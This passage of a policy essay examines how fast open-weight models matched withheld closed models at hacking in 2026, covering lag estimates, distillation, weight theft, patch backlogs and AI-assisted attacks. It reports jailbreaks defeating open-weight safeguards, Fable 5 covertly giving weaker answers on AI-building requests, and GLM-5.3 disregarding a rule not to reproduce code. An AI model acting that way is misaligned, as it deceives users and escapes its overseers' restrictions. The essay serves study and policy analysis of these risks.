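The lag could look too long if testers did too little to get the best out of open-weight models, a process researchers call elicitation. AISI did not tune its July setup for these models and said it had probably slightly underestimated them. Someone with the weights could train the model further for hacking or build better tools around it. Users of closed models can also build tools, but they can retrain the model only in ways the developer allows.

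Token limits may have the opposite effect, making the gap look smaller by holding back the strongest models more than the others. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and AISI found that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. AISI doubled the budget to 200 million tokens for its tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it. In July, AISI had also checked its narrow-task comparisons with all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. This is good evidence that the lag on short tasks does not depend on the strict limit.

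All the ranges lack active defenders, which makes them easier than many real targets. Both Doing Life ranges contain a planted path, and none of the three new ranges includes cloud services, which many companies now rely on. These gaps matter a great deal for predicting real break-ins but less for measuring the lag, because both models faced the same conditions. The comparison would mislead only if active defenders stopped one model much more often than the other, for example because it was noisier. AISI's results don't show whether they would.

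The estimated lag is also less precise than it appears, because AISI can only match an open-weight model to existing closed models, which developers release at irregular intervals. If no closed model has quite the same ability, the release dates give only a range for the lag, as they did for Kimi K3. A single developer can also shift the estimate a lot by releasing or holding back one strong model. With only a few leading open-weight models tested in 2026, it is too early to say whether the lag will stay near five months, keep shrinking or grow again.

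### The frontier has already moved

Mythos 5 was no longer at the frontier when Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it. GPT-6 Astra had been public for more than a month and could break into a network that the other two could not. Open-weight developers had caught up with the closed models of June, but they now trailed GPT-6 Astra.

Martin reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also expects this gap to close, with the abilities of today's leading closed models likely to reach open-weight models in 2027. With AISI's lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, between mid-March and mid-June. Even at the slower pace of 2025, when the lag was six to ten months, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra between May and September.

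These dates depend on open-weight developers finding the step from Mythos 5 to GPT-6 Astra no harder than the one they have just made, and on their continuing to publish their best models. Neither is certain. Zero Energy has no planted weakness, so a model may need skills that Kimi K3.1 Pro has not yet shown in finding and exploiting flaws. China's draft export rules could also let officials delay a release. The NCSC's forecast covers the whole year, so it would still be right if such setbacks stretched the lag to twelve months.

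## How can a rival reproduce a capability that was withheld?

A rival can train an equally good model independently, copy the original developer's methods, train on the withheld model's outputs (distillation), steal its weights, or get more out of a weaker model. Restricting a release slows distillation most, because distillation requires a large number of answers from the withheld model, but it does little about the other routes. By a rough calculation, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up through independent training in 6 to 17 months. Open-weight developers have taken less time than most of that range.

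### Why hacking skill comes with coding skill

A rival can reproduce a hacking capability without aiming to, by training a model to program well. A model finds security flaws in much the same way that programmers find ordinary bugs, by reading code and working out what happens in unusual cases. Carrying out a whole attack is like a long programming job, in which the model has to use tools, detect when a step has failed and try something else.

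OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives a more general reason in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argues that developers' many techniques mostly harness abilities that come from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. Lorica (2026) says in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that better prediction has accompanied gains in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Later training also matters. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 predicted about equally well, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures.

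Models gain some hacking skills faster than others. Kimi K3 was much closer to the leading models at attacking a simulated network than at exploiting browser flaws. A developer may therefore need to train specifically for the hardest skills.

### Independent training, and a formula for the lag

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls every year. They also acquire more chips. A developer with less compute than the leader can therefore eventually reach the leader's current level, even if it learns nothing from the leader's model.

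Three numbers give a rough estimate of how much later:

- f is the rival's training compute as a fraction of the leader's
- g is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year
- h is the factor by which the rival's own compute grows each year

After t years, the capability takes 1/g<sup>t</sup> of the compute the leader used, and the rival has f × h<sup>t</sup> of that amount. The rival catches up when the two are equal, which means that (g × h)<sup>t</sup> = 1/f. Solving for t gives:

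t = ln(1/f) / ln(g × h)

A reasonable value for f is 0.1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Total spending also covers experiments and serving customers, so this ratio is only a stand-in for the compute used for a particular model.

Epoch AI's best guess for g is 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so h would be 2.6 for a rival that kept pace with the industry.

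| Assumption | f | g | h | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 0.1 | 10 | 2.6 | 8.5 months |
| Methods and data improve slowly | 0.1 | 2 | 2.6 | 17 months |
| Methods and data improve quickly | 0.1 | 50 | 2.6 | 6 months |
| The rival gets no extra compute | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 12 months |

The central estimate is somewhat longer than the lags testers have observed. AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months for hacking. Epoch AI found that, on a general index of ability, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

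One possible explanation is that g is higher for developers who are catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and estimates that efficiency improves 60-fold a year. With that value, the formula gives 5.5 months. The estimate is fragile, though, because it depends on how much weight the analyst gave each level. Another explanation is that rivals don't rely on independent training alone.

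### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the time at which a rival has enough compute, but the rival must still train the model, which might take three months in Epoch AI's example. But a rival may have started long before the leader announced anything, as OpenAI must have done with GPT-5.5.

It also assumes that every developer's methods are equally good and that an improvement helps large and small developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper that Epoch AI discusses, found that the modern design of language models was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in a very small experiment, and 26 times as efficient in an experiment that used 30 times more compute. If other improvements work the same way, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute benefits less from them than the leader does.

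Existing estimates of g do not fully capture reinforcement learning and other late stages of training, because developers publish too little about these stages. This is a serious limitation for hacking, which depends on carrying out long tasks. A rival might also catch up at running attacks while remaining far behind at exploiting difficult flaws, and a single value of g can't represent that difference.

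Chinese developers have trouble getting enough advanced chips, though they can partly get around the shortage by renting computers abroad or using smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei is also limited by shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

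Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year. If its compute grew at that rate while a rival's grew 2.6-fold, f would fall from 0.1 to 0.065 in a year, and the rival's calculated lag behind Anthropic's next model would rise from 8.5 months to about 10.

The leaders' progress may also be speeding up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the prediction error of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Rivals will speed up too if they can copy the methods behind this, but the gap could widen if those methods stay secret.

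None of the three numbers depends directly on who may use the leader's model, so a restricted release barely slows independent training. Anthropic's filters may have a small effect by limiting how much the model helps rivals with their research. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI, without telling the user. After developers objected, Anthropic made the model refuse such requests or pass them openly to an older model.

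### Published research and staff who change jobs

Rivals can also use research papers, new employees, gossip, or the behavior of a released model to learn how the leader built its model. Even without details, competitors learn from an announcement that something is possible and worth spending money on. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first runner did.

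Developers have sometimes imitated new models quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its competing model with about a tenth of the compute used for o1, though Epoch's figure for o1 is speculative.

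SemiAnalysis sees the same cycle in three periods of AI development. A leading company makes an advance, then others identify what changed, reverse-engineer it and close the gap. On this account, the lag depends on whether the leader has just made a new kind of advance, so an average lag can be misleading.

Imitation is unlikely to make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend far more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy a finished training method. The leading companies can also draw ideas and people from their rivals, because they can read everything that open developers publish and they pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

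A restricted release slows this route a little, because outsiders have fewer chances to study the model. It does not stop staff from leaving with what they know. Anthropic also announced what Mythos Preview could do on the day it restricted access, so competitors knew what to aim for. Withholding the announcement would have kept that information from competitors, but it would also have left defenders without a warning.

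### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work or to write practice tasks. Distillation is often legitimate, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models.

Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT while using about 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. That is probably too optimistic for a frontier model with a broad range of skills, for which Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut compute severalfold, though probably not tenfold. If it cut compute by two thirds, f would in effect rise from 0.1 to 0.3, and the formula's central estimate would fall from 8.5 months to 4.4. This counts some of the benefit twice, because g already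 includes gains from better data, some of which comes from other models. But it shows how distillation could account for most of the difference between the calculated lag and the observed one.

A distilled model is still limited by its size. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of advanced science questions. Among smaller models trained on its answers, one with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Training on answers is also a poor substitute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, says a model usually needs reinforcement learning on a large scale to reason well in many settings, so a rival would still have to build its own training environments.

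### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills Anthropic says it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning and grading answers |
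| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

The list includes coding and tool use, which hacking draws on, but not hacking itself. Anthropic said it traced the accounts partly through data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this without Anthropic's records. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. In June Anthropic made a similar complaint about Alibaba, according to Osmonbekov (2026).

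Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens of data, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic said that Chinese developers' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because the company supports export controls on chips, and critics cite Chinese progress as evidence that the controls don't work.

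The US government joined the dispute on 22 July, about a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

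Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, responded to the accusation by writing sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in a record 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. Other AI specialists called the accusation reckless, said that officials had not justified it, and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

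Xian's reply convincingly counters the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's answers. It is weaker against the claim that Moonshot used some of them, because a developer can add such data in the last stage of training, and Fable had also been public for three days in June. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it found one case of illicit distillation involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Even if Moonshot was responsible, that would not show how much K3 gained. Distilling older Claude models is more plausible as a major source of help, since Moonshot had much more time to do it.

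### Does distillation copy the ability to build attacks?

The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was good at general tasks but poor at exploiting browser flaws. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and very little exploit-writing. A model trained on them would learn programming much better than exploit-writing. British and American testers had switched off the safeguards on the leading US models, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

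The argument is reasonable but hard to test. Exploiting a modern browser is difficult, and a developer with less compute might do badly at it even if it hadn't copied anyone. GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, scored even lower. Kimi K3.1 Pro's later success on simulated networks doesn't settle the question either, because running an attack depends more on the general skills that a distiller can collect. If K3.1 Pro scored well at building exploits, that would suggest Moonshot had found another way to train the skill.

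Restricting a release hinders distillation more than any other route. From April to June, only Anthropic's staff and about 50 partner organisations could use Mythos Preview. To distil it, a rival would have had to misuse a partner's access, and heavy use would have stood out. The public release of Fable 5 gave rivals a much better opportunity. Anthropic limited that opportunity by filtering requests about hacking and distillation, and by keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect abuse.

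Banning accounts is less effective once anyone can sign up. Anthropic says that new accounts replace the ones it bans, and that one resale network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes middlemen who resell access to models and may keep the prompts, code and records of work that pass through them. It relays an investigation based largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the size of this market is uncertain.

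### Theft of weights

An intruder or dishonest employee who copied the model's weights would have the whole capability at once, including the hacking skills that filters keep from ordinary customers. The thief would still need powerful computers to run the model, but could then retrain it or use it to produce as much data for distillation as they wanted.

Restricting access to a model does little to protect its weights from theft, because they are on the developer's computers before any customer uses the model. It helps only if it lets the developer keep copies in fewer places. Protection depends mainly on the developer's security. The California and New York laws require large companies to describe their security but do not set a standard for it.

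No theft of a model had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but this is only weak evidence that none had occurred, since a government that had stolen one would have good reason to keep quiet. Comparing publicly released models would not reveal such a theft either.

### Getting more out of a weaker model

A less capable model may be able to do some of the same work if its user gives it better tools, more attempts or a pointer to the right code. More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack once in ten tries. If its true success rate is 10% and each attempt is independent, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and an 88% chance in twenty. But repeated failures on a real network might alert the network's defenders.

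Several people have tested whether weaker models can find flaws that Anthropic says Mythos found. The results depend heavily on how much help the models get.

The easiest version of the task is to confirm a flaw in code that someone has already picked out. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the faulty section of the FreeBSD operating system, with some explanation of what that code did. All eight found the 17-year-old flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion weights at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a hundredth of the price of Mythos Preview. Results were much less consistent on a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b explained it correctly, but Alibaba's Qwen3 32B described the code as sound.

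Fort works at AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws and so benefits if people think the model matters less than the tools around it. But Fort published a follow-up that weakens the result. It tested six of the models three times each on the FreeBSD code after its developers had repaired it, and the models wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Only gpt-oss-120b was right every time. A model that raises so many false alarms can't search a large program usefully unless something else checks its reports.

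A stronger public model may do better, though not reliably. When the security company Vidoc tried to reproduce the OpenBSD result, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 failed in every one, according to The Decoder.

In a harder test, the model is told which file to examine but not what is wrong with it. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), on the blog *I've done some things*, describes such a test with nine flaws that Mythos is credited with finding. Several models could identify every flaw when someone pointed to it and told them what to look for. Without that hint, the best models with complete results found four of the nine. They included GPT-5.5 and a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4, although Gemma got extra attempts after technical failures. Each model otherwise had one try per flaw, so the ranking means little, but the drop from nine to four shows how much the hint helped.

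The closest test to unaided discovery has a model search many files. AISLE built a simple scanning system to do this, and its *System Over Model* reports that small models using the system repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look. AISLE also says it found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar then ran the system with two open-weight models on about 50 files from the relevant part of FreeBSD. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, though a second run complicated that finding. Choosing those 50 files was a large hint, since an operating system contains many thousands.

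These tests support the view that good tools can make up for some of a model's weakness in searching for flaws. They provide much less evidence about building attacks. Fort's models generated suggestions for exploiting the FreeBSD flaw, but nobody ran them, and Fort accepts that Mythos is ahead of other models in the most inventive part of this work.

Restricting Mythos could not slow this route, because the weaker models were already available. Anthropic's published findings made some of the work easier by showing which programs contained serious flaws. Once a flaw is public, an attacker can use a cheaper model to examine the affected code and look for systems that have not yet been patched.

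## Does a delay of a few months help defenders?

A delay helps defenders if they use it to fix flaws, and in 2026 they found flaws much faster than they fixed them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. By then, an open-weight model that could turn flaws into working attacks had been available for about two months.

### When the preparation window opened and closed

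If defenders get a powerful model first, they can find and repair flaws before criminals with a similar model discover them. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare in this way. That time ends when the capability becomes available without safeguards, even if the original model is still restricted.

For Mythos, the delay began on 7 April, when Anthropic launched Project Glasswing. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis published by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say the project gave defenders a head start, during which they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Fasano and colleagues add that models with similar abilities have now arrived, including GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that can build complete attacks by itself.

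Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks, tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners early access. The weights were therefore published around 28 August, 143 days after the Glasswing launch.

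Open-weight models may have only partly closed the gap in August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. For attacks on whole networks, the first good evidence of an open-weight match comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November. Defenders therefore had five to eight months, depending on the skill.

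### More flaws found than fixed

Anthropic says that by late May, Mythos Preview had flagged an estimated 23,019 flaws in open-source software, 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. People then have to check the findings and report them to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic's public dashboard tracks the flaws it has reported. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, preserved the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

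| Date | Flaws reported | Projects | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 281 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | 629 | 12% |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without one roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Many of those flaws were new in November, so the ones reported by May are a fairer test. Even if all 629 patches were for the earlier flaws, 61% of them still had no known patch more than five months later.

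Some of those flaws may not need a fix. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 245 withdrawn findings about five months into the project. Maintainers may also have fixed some flaws without Anthropic noticing. Still, VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of all findings had reached a maintainer by then and maintainers had fixed 0.8%.

By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported, according to company figures reproduced by longform.social. That is 14%, compared with about 2% of the less serious flaws.

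Anthropic says the bottleneck is now the number of people available to assess flaws and to write and distribute patches. Maintainers were already flooded with poor AI-written bug reports. Several told the company they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that so few of the flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust data they could not check. Anthropic now publishes details of findings once their disclosure period ends, which partly answers this criticism. The dashboard covers only open-source projects, so its figures probably understate what the delay achieved. Glasswing partners such as Apple and Microsoft have paid security teams and may have fixed their own products much faster.

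The US government has tried to speed up repairs through Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Trump's June executive order called for. It collects findings from government and industry, ranks them by urgency and coordinates patches. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that it does not order companies to fix anything. At its launch in July, the White House had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect its collection of unpatched flaws, which would be very valuable to a thief.

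*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but said Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle has apparently not published how many flaws it has received or helped to fix, so outsiders cannot compare it with Glasswing.

Organisations need help with priorities because they face far more reports than Anthropic's. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams now expects about 66,000 new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws in 2026, or 181 a day, according to CIS's *Security Stagflation*. New entries in the first half of the year were 46% above the forum's February forecast. The increase comes partly from AI-assisted discovery and partly from organisations clearing a backlog of older flaws.

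### Is the window long enough to install patches?

A patch protects people only after they install it. According to Anthropic, the convention is for a person who finds a flaw to make it public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch is released if the patch comes within those 90 days. The 45 days give users time to update.

If a developer finishes a patch just before day 90, users have until about day 135 to install it, nearly four and a half months after the discovery. The table compares that timetable with the observed window for GLM-5.3 and the two ends of AISI's estimated lag.

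| Length of the window | Latest discovery that leaves 135 days |
|---|---|
| 4 months | None |
| 143 days (Glasswing to GLM-5.3) | Day 8 |
| 7 months | About day 78 |

A few months is therefore enough for flaws that defenders find early and patch on schedule, and for flaws they can patch quickly. It is too short for most of what Glasswing found, because so many still had no patch in November. The 45 days are also only an allowance, and the actual time varies. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may have to schedule a safe time to restart a machine.

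A patch can put users at risk once attackers have a good enough model. In open-source software, the repaired code is often public before users receive the update, and it shows what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such repairs in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. To be attacked, a user would only need to visit a malicious web page.

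Given this result, the 45-day allowance looks too generous. After the window closes, developers need to deliver repairs sooner after publishing them, and users need to install updates faster. The delay provided time to make those changes as well as to fix individual flaws.

### How often do open-weight models refuse?

Developers of closed models lose some control when an equivalent open-weight model appears, because attackers can use that model instead. How much this matters depends partly on how the open-weight model behaves before anyone modifies it.

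In 2026 tests, the models rarely refused hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's short hacking tasks, mostly ones that required working out how a compiled program works, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and, as Martin notes, needed no jailbreak or modification.

The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result with GLM-5.2, which refused none of the group's hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) was less negative, calling the model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

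*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios on which Irregular tested it. Fasano and colleagues found some safeguards in GLM-5.3, but simple techniques defeated them between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial reason to publicise that comparison, but the other testers' results are consistent with it.

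The Next Web reports that testers at the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two closed models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. Google and xAI can at least fix a weakness for every customer, while Z.ai can do so only on its own service.

Open-weight models can also cause trouble for the defenders who use them. In another of Irregular's tests, researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. Irregular advised organisations to check how reliably the model follows restrictions before giving it wide access to their systems.

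### What an attack costs

Open-weight models have also made automated attacks cheaper. AISI compared prices in July for models with roughly similar abilities.

| What AISI measured | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A full-length run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range | About $85 (Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2), $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| A short task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Claude Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
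| A short task that both models always solved | $12.50 (Claude Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so real costs may differ. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much weaker than the Claude models at attacking whole networks, so its $1.19 run is less likely to succeed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's newer ranges cost about $42 each on average, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That figure leaves out failed attempts, which an attacker also has to pay for. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts on the easier range, so if failures cost as much as successes, each success there costs about $140. That is still a small sum for a criminal who hopes to extort thousands from a small company.

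All these prices are for using a model on somebody else's computers, where the operator could notice an attack. An attacker who wants privacy needs chips with enough memory to hold the weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which at one byte each would require ten of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips. In practice, an attacker would probably rent two servers with eight chips each.

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an April 2026 Interconnects post, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that running a model with 8 trillion weights would take about 100 H100s and cost around $10,000 a day. At the same rate per chip, 16 chips would cost $1,600 a day. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so at one byte per weight it would need at least 35 chips, or $3,500 a day. Attackers could cut these costs by compressing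 the weights, usually with some loss of quality.

An organised gang can run these models, though a teenager with a laptop can't. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that such private use is the bigger danger. Saxe writes that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. One person could supervise several agents as they break into networks, stay hidden and spread, and no developer could ban the account.

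### The attacks of autumn 2026

In October, companies and researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people online began to call the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) lists a flaw called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a software development platform. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

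A disclosure often means that defenders found a flaw before anyone used it, so a wave of disclosures is different from a wave of attacks. Lambert took the strain on responders as a sign that the system was working. But attackers also learn from each disclosure where to look, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows how cheaply a model can use that information.

Attacks also rose. On 24 November, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

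The NCSC dates the rise from September, and that timing fits several explanations, not only the release of open-weight models. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and criminals had been adopting AI tools all year.

The NCSC's account is the best evidence that open-weight models played a part. The agency says attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to models, but it is unclear how many used each. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not fundamentally new. It thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests that most attackers did not rely on the kind of secret flaws Mythos finds.

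Other attacks clearly involved closed models, so withholding open weights would not have stopped them. In June the security firm OALABS described a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies (reported in Uren, 2026, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*). The hacker had little skill and claimed to be doing authorised security work. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. According to Data Governance Signal, Google reported in November that attackers were using stolen credentials for AI models.

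AI played a smaller part in the theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. A Futurism report on Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of one of Binance's AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal said the hijacking was the only new step and the others needed no AI.

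None of these accounts links a named victim to an open-weight model. That is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because developers can investigate misuse of their own services but have no records of what people do with models they run privately. Investigators are therefore more likely to trace attacks to closed models, even if criminals use both kinds equally.

### The case against delay

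Critics of restricted release argue that it protects a few chosen organisations. About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview in April, and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to a Mythos model only about five months later. Small hospitals, foreign banks and volunteer programmers without access had to wait for others to find the flaws in their software. Lambert wrote in April that relying on one private company to determine the security of essential international infrastructure could not last.

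The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* adds that restriction concentrates power over AI in a few Silicon Valley companies. The think tank also objects that Washington and the industry spend heavily on keeping bad actors out but underfund work to make society more resistant to attack.

Uren argues that restriction cannot work for long, because ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model and developers often can't tell attackers from defenders. Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also urged organisations to get ready.

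Others doubt that the withheld model adds much to what its users can already do. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos. If so, restricting the model mainly deprives defenders of a convenient tool.

Open release also helps defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI finds this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

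The patching figures weaken the complaint that only a chosen few got access to Mythos, at least for open-source software. Maintainers already had more reports than they could handle, so wider access in April would probably have produced more reports but not many more patches. The complaint is stronger for private software, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Companies without access couldn't use Mythos to examine their own code, even if they had programmers ready to fix it.

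Uren is probably right that the capability could not stay restricted for long, but Anthropic never claimed that it could. A temporary delay is worthwhile if defenders fix enough vulnerabilities during it to outweigh the harm to those without access. The Stimson Center's objection is more serious because the effort fell short on fixing vulnerabilities. The same delay would have helped more if governments and companies had paid for more people to check findings and write patches.

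### How Nathan Lambert's view changed

Lambert is a useful critic because he publishes his predictions and revisited them when events went against them. In the April Interconnects post, he argued that people were citing Mythos to argue against open-weight models in general, much as they had cited GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He wanted people to study specific dangers and warned that a country that banned open models would lose its influence over the technology.

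He still welcomed the delay, calling it "a total blessing" that open developers took 6 to 18 months to reproduce what closed labs could do. He expected the cost of running a model as large as Mythos to keep most people from using it, and he conceded that hacking might turn out to be a red line beyond which releasing weights was morally grey.

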